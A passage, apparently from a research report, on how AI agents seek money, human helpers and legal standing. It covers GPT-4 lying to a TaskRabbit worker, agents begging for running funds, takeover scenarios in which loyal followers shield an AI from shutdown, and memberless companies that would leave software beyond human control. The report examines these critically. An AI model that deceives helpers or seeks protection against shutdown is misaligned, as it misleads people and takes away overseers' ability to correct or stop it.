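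The canvassers had good reasons to try, since the firm's staff earned £140 an hour and the best could win up to £1,000. But they were typing, whereas they usually work face to face. In the earlier experiments, on political opinions, the AI lost its advantage over champion debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. Its strength there seemed to come largely from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run that test for donations, so a canvasser on a doorstep might do better against the AI than one at a keyboard.

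The experiment did not test whether an AI can raise money for itself, and an AI that tried would lack several of the advantages this one had. Save the Children is a well-known charity, so the AI could describe what a donation does for a child without having to explain why the charity deserved the money. An agent raising money for its server bill has no comparable facts to offer. The donors were also being paid to have the conversation, and the money they gave away was a bonus they had just received.

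Even if all this carried over, an agent that costs $12 a day and gains 21 pence per conversation would need more than 40 conversations a day to break even, before paying for the conversations themselves. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, the conversations with the AI and the canvasser no longer had any detectable effect on how much people gave away.

Participants in the experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. An agent that honestly asks for money for itself has to reveal that it's an AI. To keep people unaware of this, as in the experiments, it would have to lie, for example by claiming to collect for a charity. Lying might well work, because participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to how much they felt their partner had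 made things up.

### Agents that ask for themselves

In September 2026, some agents openly asked for money to keep running. They came from iLands, a platform where users create AI characters with their own memory and internet access. Each agent uses up a budget of tokens as it acts, and when the budget runs out, it becomes inactive until somebody adds money. The Greek business site newmoney puts the number of active agents at around 80,000 in its article *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*.

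Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks with subject lines that identified the sender as an AI agent. One agent, Yun, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that its advertisement had attracted no orders in 26 days. Its profile picture appeared to show a child, which may have made the appeal more effective even though the email identified Yun as an AI agent.

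Another agent, Pip, did better by emailing Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind who studies machine minds, to ask for small paid jobs. Shevlin posted the email on X, and according to iLands, one reader then paid Pip $20 for work and another paid $50 a day later for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. Both buyers knew they were paying an AI, and the second paid because Pip was one. But the sales came only after a well-known person had publicised the email, much as Truth Terminal's first large gift came from a famous investor.

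*Искусственный интеллект научился попрошайничать* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that iLands founder Kaixin Tang apologised for the emails but said the company's review had found no instruction from the platform and no people directing them. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Even if it is true, the company chose to give the agents a shrinking budget, an email account and a reason to look for money, so it is unsurprising that they begged.

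These emails resemble an agent raising its own funds more closely than Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment does, but they are much weaker evidence because nobody has published how many were sent or how much money they raised. The two known payments total $70, which would cover almost six days of running an agent that costs $12 a day.

### The TaskRabbit episode

The best-known case of an AI deceiving a worker is from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. The group that later became METR was testing whether the model could acquire resources and get around obstacles. When it needed to solve a CAPTCHA, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the puzzle.

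OpenAI's summary in the GPT-4 system card, the safety report published with the model, left out most of what the testers did. The model couldn't browse the web, so a researcher did that for it and also suggested TaskRabbit, but the model came up with the lie. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing excuse to get past a direct question, but not that it could have found and hired a worker alone. Newer agents can operate a browser and post a job themselves, so a similar test today would need much less help from people.

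### What helpers would do if they knew

The TaskRabbit worker might have stopped after an honest answer, or might have taken the money anyway. A useful question about any helper is what they would do if they knew who the client was and what the help was for, since these two facts can have very different effects.

| Helper | What they knew | Likely effect of the whole truth |
|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit worker | Suspected a robot, but accepted a false denial | Unclear, though they cared enough to ask |
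| Reece Rogers | The client was a bot | He stopped when he learned the purpose |
| Donors in the experiment | The charity, but not who was asking | Probably small, since the charity did get the money |
| Pip's customers | Pip was an AI trying to keep running | None |
| Applicants to open email accounts | The site was for AI clients, but not what the accounts were for | Some would leave |

Rogers's case is the most informative because he knew he would be working for an AI agent before he learned what the work was. He had signed up specifically to work for agents, so that didn't put him off, but he lost interest when he learned that he would be promoting a start-up. A journalist named Ratliff, who had staffed a start-up with AI agents, told Scientific American that everyone who applied to work there also knew that agents would supervise them. But people who would hate to work for an AI wouldn't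 have signed up or applied in either case.

This matters for disclosure rules, which would require an agent or its operator to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to label clients accurately and to show workers whether a task came by API, MCP or web page. Showing the channel would be easy to enforce, because RentAHuman's own server records it and the client can't change it, but it would tell workers only how the task arrived. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, although being persuaded by an AI is different from giving it money or a bank account.

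A rule about purpose would cover people like Rogers but would be much harder to enforce. A client can truthfully describe the immediate job, such as phoning a library, without saying how the answer will be used. Dishonest clients would break the rule, and an honest operator may not know what his agent will do with an account next month.

Disclosure also works badly when one helper can easily replace another. One client on RentAHuman offered 15 people $15 each to open an email account and register it with a phone service, and 87 applied. If the full truth had put off 80% of them, 17 would have remained, enough to fill every place. Disclosure would have protected 70 people from taking part in something they objected to, which is worth doing, but the site would have had to remove the task to keep the client from getting the accounts.

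Knowing that a request comes from an AI agent makes more difference when the agent needs a particular person's help. Matplotlib's maintainers could reject MJ Rathbun's code because they knew it came from an agent and no other volunteer could overrule them. In a British test in 2026, a maintainer also resisted pressure from an agent. Disclosure rules are therefore likely to help most with people in such positions, including bank staff who approve accounts and administrators who grant access to company systems. They would have the least effect on people who already know they are dealing with an agent and still want to help, whether from conviction or, like Ayrey, because they say the model persuaded them.

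## Advocates for AI rights and autonomy

Some people help AI systems because they believe it is right. Most of them sign petitions, found organisations or write law articles, and never send an agent money or lend it a bank account. The main thing they can give is legitimacy, and whether they give it depends on what they ask for.

### Welfare, rights and the fate of one system

Advocates and their critics often confuse three claims. The first, about welfare, is that an AI system may be able to suffer or do well, so how people treat it may matter morally. The second, about rights, is that the law should, for example, let AI systems own property or forbid people to delete them. The third, about a particular system, is that a company should keep it running or that its operator should set it free.

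A person can hold any one of these views without the others. A philosopher may worry that chatbots could suffer and conclude that companies should stop building them. Two scholars discussed below want AI systems to have property rights for the sake of human safety, whether or not the systems feel anything. A novelist may want GPT-4o back only because it edited her drafts well.

| What the advocate asks for | Effect on legitimacy if others agree |
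|---|---|
| Don't be cruel to AI systems that might suffer | Very little, because the operator still owns the system and can switch it off |
| Let AI systems own property and make contracts | Large, because others would treat an agent's holdings as its own |
| Forbid people to delete AI systems | Large, because switching one off would become a wrong |
| Keep offering GPT-4o to customers | Small, because the company still runs it |
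| Let Truth Terminal answer only to itself | Large, but for one agent only |

Animal law shows that protecting welfare can be very different from granting rights. In many countries it is a crime to torture a cow, but the cow can't own a field, and the farmer may sell or slaughter it. Similar protection for an AI system would not give it any more power.

The table's condition also matters, because an advocate whom nobody heeds has given an agent nothing.

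### Organisations that speak for AI systems

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) grew out of conversations between Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, and Maya, a ChatGPT character that ran on GPT-4o. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) dates its founding to December 2024. Its entry in Stanford CodeX's legal technology directory, *United Foundation for AI Rights*, lists it as an active non-profit in Houston. UFAIR said it consisted of three humans and seven AIs, according to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*.

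UFAIR's stated beliefs are more cautious than its demands. According to Maya's replies in an interview with The Guardian, relayed in Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?*, the group doesn't claim that all AI systems are conscious and keeps watch in case one is. That is a claim about welfare, but the replies also listed protection from "deletion, denial and forced obedience" as a key goal, which is a demand for rights. An operator who could neither delete a system nor make it obey would lose most of their control over it.

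In October 2025 UFAIR called on companies to stop deleting AI systems that had contributed to public research, advocacy, testimony or culture. It described such deletions as "digital erasure". But a user could quickly qualify a chatbot for this protection by arranging for it to give an interview, without showing that it has any welfare to protect.

UFAIR's seven AI members add little to its case. Although they have different names, they all ran on the same model, so they aren't independent witnesses. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to that model in April 2025 because its answers were too flattering and agreeable. If a user who cares about AI welfare asks such a model whether it wants protection, it will most likely say yes.

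Other groups use the word "rights" for much milder demands. The AI Rights Foundation's *AI Rights Charter v0.1* (2026) explicitly does not assert legal personhood for AI. It would require each AI system's actions to be traceable to an identity record, which would have helped anyone trying to find MJ Rathbun's operator. It would also require an AI's identity to persist across updates unless someone explicitly revokes it. Whoever can revoke the identity keeps control, so the charter would do much less for an agent's independence than UFAIR's demands would.

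### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The far larger movement formed around a single model, GPT-4o. It was the default in ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests spread on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

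For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts made by 381 accounts in the first nine days. Two researchers marked whether each post had each of ten features, such as treating the model as a companion. They agreed on 95% of these decisions, but Cohen's kappa averaged only 0.51, partly because most features were rare.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% expressed a practical dependence on it, and about 6% expressed both. One user wrote of a character she had named, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar reactions in Japanese, including a comment that the old model had felt like "a friend of my heart".

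The 13% figure probably overstates how many people missed GPT-4o for their work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were coded for productivity. Most of the rest of the 13% seem to have been coded for feeling valued and understood, which is hard to distinguish from attachment. The ten most active accounts also wrote 28% of the posts, so a few enthusiasts are overrepresented.

The movement Lai describes as a "rights-based protest" was about users' own rights, not a model's right to exist. Her category covers language about choice, consent and a say in the company's decisions. Such language appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of those that didn't. It appeared in about half of the 31 posts that used words like "forced".

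*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study that also covers the second protest. It draws on 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, labeled 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify and 27,560 of those as containing a specific demand.

| Demand | Posts | Share of posts with a demand |
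|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 12,748 | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42% |
| Rights and welfare of humans, users or AI | 3,371 | 12% |
| Preserve the model, or let people run it themselves | 976 | 4% |

A post could contain several demands. The rights category covers both people and AI systems, so an unknown share of its 3,371 posts demanded rights or welfare for AI. Even if all of them did, that would be 6% of the classified posts. Wu has so far tested the coding of users' reasons, on 200 posts, but not the coding of their demands. An error of a few percentage points would still leave few of these users campaigning for AI systems in general.

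Publishing GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the smallest category in the table, but it would have weakened OpenAI's control the most. OpenAI could restore the model and later retire it. If it had published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could have kept a copy running, and nobody could have recalled every copy.

The campaign also raised a safety worry. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it. If a company trains a model to please, some users will grow attached to it, and their protests will make it harder to withdraw than a model people like less, even if it is the less safe of the two. According to Wu, one member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped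 it would die soon.

GPT-4o's return in August 2025 shows that users can delay a model's retirement, in this case by about six months. But a second, larger protest failed, and OpenAI never lost the ability to switch the model off.

### How many people favour rights for AI

Survey results on AI rights vary widely with the question asked. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, runs a survey of American adults called AIMS. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Both figures assume that the AI is sentient, which is the hardest question to settle, so they don't show how many people want rights for ChatGPT. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that moral concern for AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023 and that the institute ran the survey again in 2025.

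In the same survey, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% thought both that a sentient AI would deserve respect and that nobody should build one. Concern for AI welfare can therefore lead to fewer AI systems being built.

A more recent poll avoided the word "sentient" but asked an unusual group. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* questioned 353 people in September 2025, all of whom had used AI for mental health or emotional support. It asked which statement was closest to their view:

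| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations | 38% |
| No AI should have legal rights, whatever it can do | 34% |
| Advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans | 8% |
| Not sure | 20% |

The margin of error was 6.8 points, so the gap between the first two answers could easily be due to chance. A third of the people who confide in chatbots ruled out rights altogether, although they might be expected to be the most sympathetic. Most of those who favoured some rights chose the option that included obligations, and people who chose it may care more about holding AI systems accountable than about protecting them.

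*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who work in the field whether an AI system "will ever need to be granted protections similar to human-rights". This newest question is even harder to interpret than the earlier ones, because a committed opponent of such protections could answer yes if he expects them to be granted in 200 years.

Support for rights might grow as more people treat AI systems as companions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27% of 4,031 American adults online as users of AI for emotional or social purposes. The share was 38% among people aged 30 to 49 and 14% among those over 65. Such users are a far bigger audience for campaigners than the 6,270 accounts that posted about GPT-4o, though most are not campaigners themselves and many may only want occasional advice after an argument.

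Specialists expect a political dispute over the rights of digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences of their own, if any ever exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), about 50 experts forecast public opinion ten years after the first one. Their median forecasts were that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights beyond that. Their median estimate was a 37.5% chance that the issue would become one of the five most contentious in American politics. Individual answers varied enormously, and all the forecasts are speculative.

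### Property rights as a reason to keep the peace

Most campaigners argue that rights would be good for AI systems. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that certain rights would be good for humans. Their argument concerns future systems that can make and carry out long-term plans, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of these systems will have goals that humans don't share.
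2. Under present law, people may switch off or retrain such a system and keep whatever it has earned, so it can expect them to frustrate its goals.
3. Each side therefore has reason to disable the other before the other acts.
4. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would let the two sides trade safely.
5. Over time, the gains from trade would exceed what either side could expect from a conflict.

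The third step is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with the humans' payoff first in each cell.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

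Trade changes this because it can continue for years. Suppose an AI system gains 5 from trade every year and values each year at 90% of the one before. Trade is then worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 in total. If winning a conflict is worth 200 and losing is worth nothing, an attack is worth 200 times its chance of success, so the system does better by trading if that chance is below 25%.

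Salib and Goldstein think a right against needless cruelty, like the one some animals have, would do little for safety. In the example, such a right would make the system's life less unpleasant without giving it the 50 it would lose by attacking.

The argument weakens as an AI system's chance of winning rises or its gains from trade fall. If the system becomes strong enough to win half the time, an attack is worth 100 and trade no longer restrains it. If human work becomes less useful to it and trade brings only 1 a year, the stream is worth 10, and a 5% chance of victory is enough to remove the restraint. So the argument works best for systems that are capable enough to be worth trading with but would probably lose a fight. It also applies only to systems that care about the distant future, and nobody has shown that current agents have stable goals of that kind.

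Property rights could also raise an AI system's chance of winning a conflict. A system that is allowed to keep its earnings can save them, buy more computing power and hire people. If this raised its chance of victory from 10% to 30% over some years, the rights that had prevented an early attack would have helped pay for a later one. A defender of these rights can answer that the system's growing wealth would also give it more to lose, provided a conflict would destroy that wealth.

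### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

A more modest proposal requires no change to the law. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, starts from the fact that training can give a model wants its developers never intended. For example, a model might want a high score on its task whether or not the work is any good. The developer could then promise it a high score as long as nobody catches it undermining human control.

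The post compares this with hunger. Most people would steal to avoid starving, so stable societies try to let people eat without stealing. Similarly, an AI system that can get its high score honestly has less reason to disable the software that monitors it. It may also focus more on the work, which matters when the work is safety research that people find hard to check.

To find out what a system wants, a developer would offer it choices on real tasks:

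1. Set a neutral outcome that the system gets if someone catches it misbehaving.
2. Find a cheap reward that the system values about as much as a 99% chance of getting the cheap thing it wants most.
3. Give it that reward whenever it appears to cooperate, with a small bonus for good work.

Let *V* be the value of what the system wants most, count the neutral outcome as zero, and let *c* be the system's confidence that the developer will keep the promise. Cooperating is worth 0.99 × *c* × *V*, and a rebellion with probability *p* of success is worth *p* × *V*. The system cooperates if *p* is less than 0.99 × *c*. With 90% confidence in the developer, it would rebel only if it were at least 89% sure of winning. With 20% confidence, a 20% chance would be enough, so breaking such promises in tests would undermine the plan.

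Redwood Research lists several ways this could go wrong. A system might hide what it wants because it expects disapproval, or it might want things that are hard to grant, such as influence over the models a company uses for its most important work. In the post's example, 90% of a system's motives are easy to satisfy and 10% are a desire for power. Satisfying the 90% would leave the desire for power driving the system's behavior, though the system would still have a reward to lose if caught.

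The post describes a trial of two runs with Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for finishing the task. In the other, it rejected both options. It generally denied having such preferences. With only two runs, and the proposal included in the prompt, the trial is far too weak to establish what the model wants. The experimenter did make the donation, and the plan depends on that kind of follow-through.

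Meeting AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy supplies almost no legitimacy, because no court or customer has to recognise anything and the developer can stop at any time. The post contrasts this with legal rights, which might let ambitious AI systems outcompete humans in the economy. In the GPT-4o case, storing the retired model's files would take few resources and would satisfy a preference not to be erased, if the model had one, but it wouldn't have satisfied users who wanted to talk to it.

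### The worry that rights would entrench AI systems

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, has called demands for AI rights a "huge mistake". He fears that people would lose the right to shut down systems that already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Bengio, Microsoft's AI head Mustafa Suleyman and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon. Some legislatures have already acted on AI personhood, as the next section explains.

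This worry is reasonable because an AI system with rights, unlike a human owner, needn't grow old, would never pass its estate to heirs, and could put copies of itself to work, each earning money. Removing a right is also politically harder than refusing to grant it, because by then people and companies would have contracts with the system and would lose money if it disappeared.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that rights needn't rule out shutdown. Lawyers rarely treat rights as absolute. Courts weigh them against other interests, and the state can take away a person's liberty if it follows due process (fair procedures such as a hearing). On this approach, an AI system could have a right to keep running, and people could still switch it off for good reason.

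Hearings take time, though, and MJ Rathbun published its attack on a matplotlib maintainer within hours. A workable rule would probably let people pause a system immediately and require a hearing only before deleting it. Acting before a hearing is easier to justify for software than for people, because a paused program can resume exactly where it stopped, while a prisoner permanently loses the time spent in prison.

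Property rights may not achieve what Salib and Goldstein want without some protection against shutdown, because an AI's right to sue over an unpaid bill is of little use if the customer can delete the AI. Bengio's worry therefore applies to their proposal too, even though they ask only for the kinds of private rights that companies already have. The disagreement is over whether a court could reliably tell a dangerous system from an inconvenient one in time to act.

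Suleyman's main objection concerns what he called "seemingly conscious AI" in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. These systems would imitate the outward signs of consciousness so well that people would believe they are conscious. He thought developers could build one within a few years, mostly with existing methods. His central fear was that many users would then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Inside Telecom's *When AI Speaks Back and Demands Rights* also reports his warning of psychological risks to people who see a person in the software. He wants companies to stop giving their products personalities that suggest an inner life.

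UFAIR seems to fit his description closely, since a businessman founded it with a chatbot he called "darling". The GPT-4o protests fit only partly, because many users described the model as a friend with a soul but hardly any asked for it to have legal rights.

A system that seems conscious can also be conscious. Suleyman gives good reasons to distrust what chatbots write about themselves, but those reasons apply equally to denials. A company could train a model to say that it feels nothing, and that statement would be no better evidence than Maya's. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median forecast that 11.5% of digital minds would falsely deny having experiences. Companies that sell AI systems also have a financial interest in the law continuing to treat those systems as products, which is a reason to check Suleyman's argument carefully but not to reject it.

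His practical advice is still mostly sound despite this reply. Someone who thinks AI welfare is a serious possibility should also want companies not to fake signs of it, because fake signs make real ones harder to recognise.

### Devoted followers as a shield

Some writers on AI risk imagine supporters going much further than petitions. An essay from April 2025, which its author called half an April Fools' joke, considers people who would side with an AI system that threatened humanity. It divides them into "rationalists", who agree with the system's goals, and "believers", who care about the system itself. If an AI took control of nuclear weapons in order to make paperclips, rationalists would help because they think paperclips and an enforced peace are worth it, while believers would prefer staples but help out of loyalty.

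Distinguishing believers from rationalists is useful because different evidence would change their minds. Proof that the AI's plan would fail might deter a rationalist. A believer might not care about the plan, and would be more likely to leave if she concluded that the character she loved was a performance. In the earlier terms for supporters, believers act out of attachment and rationalists mostly out of conviction. The GPT-4o users who mourned a friend resemble believers, except that the model they defended wasn't trying to seize anything.

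The essay suggests that an AI system could find the few people whose help would matter most, such as someone authorised to override a shutdown. One such person could help it more than thousands of people posting on X. But no documented case comes close, and organisations already guard against disloyal insiders by requiring two people to approve critical actions.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a hypothetical AI system that can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't seize power stations or weapons without a serious risk that people will shut it down. Such a system would do better to build a movement first. As the number of followers grew, shutting the system down would become politically damaging, so the followers would form a protective "cocoon". The system would wait until later to pursue goals they might have opposed.

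In the scenario, the AI sends out messages that some people take as religion and others as a metaphor for a profitable partnership between people and machines. The most cynical join early because they understand that the AI will win. The more cynical groups have reasons not to correct the less cynical ones. On this account, human leaders have built movements this way, so an AI wouldn't need supernatural powers of persuasion.

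The scenario requires AI progress to slow down at the stage where systems can persuade but can't take over directly. It also requires one system, or a few, to be far ahead, since otherwise a rival might try something faster. The system must also have long-term goals, hide them successfully and have a company behind it that prefers profit to caution.

The author scores current conditions out of ten, where ten most favours the threat. Planning ability and influence each get 3, while the dominance of a single system and the protection that AI movements already enjoy each get 2. The highest score, 8, is for how unthinkable it would be to shut down AI in general. These scores are one person's impressions, and the author calls the whole argument "very uncertain".

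Both the essay and the cocoon scenario are conjecture. The GPT-4o campaign is the nearest real test, and it gives them limited support. Users became attached to the model without it planning this, and their attachment changed OpenAI's decision within days. But the movement never protected a system shown to be dangerous, and OpenAI later retired the model anyway. Even the cocoon scenario's author lowered one of the scores because OpenAI had limited access to GPT-4o. A movement would also need its followers to stay for years, but in the charity experiment the AI's effect on donors was undetectable within months.

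### Whether advocates are collaborators

The April 2025 essay calls supporters of a dangerous AI "quislings" and "traitors". Using these words for people who campaign for AI rights assumes that the AI system is an enemy, that the advocates know it, and that the system has no moral claim on them. None of these assumptions is true of a typical GPT-4o user, and the last is what advocates and critics disagree about.

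Nobody can yet say with any confidence whether any AI system will ever be able to suffer. If some future systems can, the people who spoke up for them early will have been right, as campaigners against cruelty to animals were, and if none ever can, their sympathy will have been misplaced. Calling these advocates traitors discourages people from looking at the evidence, and it may also lead advocates to distrust safety researchers whose help they need.

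Defenders of the harsher language can fairly say that good intentions don't reduce the risk. A law against deleting AI systems would restrict people equally whether or not its drafters were right about consciousness. That is a good reason to examine what each proposal would do, which doesn't require guessing at an advocate's loyalty. It applies just as much to proposals from legal scholars who care only about human safety.

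A supporter may be morally right to help an AI system, but how they help still matters. An advocate who lobbies for a law against deleting AI systems leaves the decision to voters and courts, whereas Ilse made it for everyone else by opening a bank account so that an agent could escape its operator.

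## Legal standing: who owns for an agent and who answers for it

Ilse, the invented supporter, opened a bank account so that an agent could keep running after its operator decided to switch it off, and the bank has only her name on record. Because the agent isn't a legal person, it can't sue Ilse if it earns $3,000 and she spends the money on a holiday, and anyone it cheats out of $3,000 can't sue it.

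*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) defines legal personhood as the capacity to bear rights and duties within a legal system. A legal person can own a house, sign a contract, sue and be sued, and it needn't be human or conscious. Roman law treated towns and religious bodies as persons, and New Zealand has granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River. Companies have legal personhood because it is useful. A company can keep its lease when its founders die, and a creditor can sue one company instead of 500 shareholders.

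Legislatures and courts could extend legal personhood to software, but they haven't. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest, 2024) draws on the author's experience as a federal judge and argues that personhood has never had a single definition in American law. For now, software is property. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that a person hurt by a robot has to sue somebody else. An AI agent isn't a legal agent either, because only a person can act as one for someone else, as *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (Powell) points out. The law treats the software more like a tool that its operator uses.

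Baeyaert stresses that personhood and liability are separate questions. A legislature can make operators liable for what their agents do without giving the agents any legal status.

### Holding property on an agent's behalf

People often say that an agent owns a wallet or a company. A good way to check this is to ask who could go to court if the money went elsewhere.

When a person like Ilse holds the money, it is legally hers, so her creditors can seize it and her heirs can inherit it. A trustee has less freedom, because a beneficiary can sue a trustee who ignores the trust's terms. A chatbot can't sue, so an ordinary trust for its benefit would probably fail. Many American states allow trusts for a purpose, which a named human can enforce, but these trusts are often limited to 21 years. A company or foundation, such as the one Ayrey set up for Truth Terminal, owns its property outright.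 Its directors may choose to follow the chatbot's instructions, but the chatbot can't legally compel them to.

Some firms sell companies for agents to run. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes an agent getting a limited liability company (LLC), a bank account and a card within 15 minutes. An LLC's owners don't normally have to pay its debts. The operator passes an identity check, and the operator's parent company owns 100% of the LLC, so the agent runs the business without owning any of it. The operator can take the LLC's revenue or dissolve the LLC.

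An agent wouldn't become its own owner if its operator disappeared. Fagan notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) that property law can reassign abandoned things to new owners. He thinks AI systems that copy themselves and earn money will complicate these rules, which depend on tracing property to somebody.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way around all this in 2014. He accepts that software isn't a legal person. His idea is to put a program in charge of a company, which already is one. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

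1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, which commits the company to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program's hardware, and any rights in its software, to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Suppose the program buys and resells online storage. The company now owns the server, the earnings and the program itself. When the program accepts an order, the company has a contract. Nobody inside the company has the power to overrule the program, though regulators can still fine the company, customers can sue it and the state can seek to dissolve it. The program needn't be clever, but it does need some way to answer lawsuits, since a defendant who doesn't respond loses automatically. The founder could hire a lawyer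 in advance to do this.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Scherer (2018) argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that courts wouldn't let a company continue after its last member left. He relies partly on New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's operative rules, and that several states let an LLC exist before it has any members. Under a model statute that some states have adopted, an LLC must dissolve after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved company still exists legally while somebody settles its affairs, which can take years.

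Bayern shows that memberless companies are legally possible, but these statutes were meant for "shelf" companies that do not yet have an owner. He acknowledges that a permanently memberless company is different. A judge could accept a company that has no members for a few months but refuse to let a founder leave one that way forever.

Bayern's fallback methods avoid the problem. The founder can set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each company then has a member, but no human controls either. Or she can recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 would vote in favour, so no change could pass. He thinks four people who like the project would usually be enough, if the agreement required all four to consent before anyone interfered with the program. Those four would knowingly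 support the program by giving up their own power to intervene.

Bayern also doubts that anybody could object. He imagines a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company. They have suffered no legal wrong, and it is unclear what a court should do with the house if it dissolved the company. This argument works well for a harmless robot, but a customer whom the company had cheated would have a claim and a good reason to attack its structure.

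### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's legal argument and is alarmed by it. He uses the term for legal entities with no human controllers, and expects them to be most successful in crime, because police can't arrest a program and punishment wouldn't deter it. A company would give the program a name to trade under and hide from customers that no human was in charge.

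LoPucki blames company law for making this hard to prevent. He argues that software can legally control most types of company in most countries, and that a company can move to a different legal system if its own becomes strict. American states generally don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registration fees, so a state that demanded more information would lose business to one that didn't.

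Congress tried to fix the information problem in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report the people who own or control them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's effect. Banks still ask who is behind a business account, and since 2019 the tax authority has required most companies that apply for a tax number to name an individual responsible for them. But a founder could lie, or give her own name and then withdraw, and a company that uses only cryptocurrency may not need a bank.

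An article in Technical.ly points out that courts could order an AI-run company to pay damages or to stop doing something, as they can with any LLC. But a victim who wins damages can collect only what the company still has, and a program can empty a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds.

LoPucki was too quick to assume that such companies could support themselves. He wrote that researchers might already have solved the problem of income, and cited programs that beat people at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. Eight years later, agents such as Sami were still earning far less than they cost to run. A memberless company that can't pay its server bill depends on donors, who can stop giving.

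No memberless company run by software has come to light, and no court is known to have ruled on one. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because operating agreements are private. The closest claim comes from the ClawBank project, which announced in May 2026, according to JBizNews, that an agent called Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio without direct instructions and obtained a tax number. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the claim as unproven and quotes the agent's boast, "I do not need permission to exist." Even if the claim is true, it only concerns who filed the paperwork, and an LLC with a human member is an ordinary company no matter who registered it.

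### State laws for and against

Some states have denied personhood to AI by statute, while Delaware is considering a new kind of company for AI agents to run.

| State and measure | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, Code section 5-346 | AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment can't receive personhood | In force since 2022 |
| North Dakota, House Bill 1361 | The legal definition of "person" excludes AI | Enacted in 2023 |
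| Utah, House Bill 249 | Government bodies, including courts, may not grant or recognise legal personhood in AI | In force since 2024 |
| Ohio, House Bill 469 | AI couldn't be a legal person, own property or serve as a company's manager, director or officer | Introduced in 2025; lapses after 2026 unless enacted |
| Delaware, draft bill of 2026 | An AI agent could manage a new type of company during a trial | Due before legislators in January 2027 |

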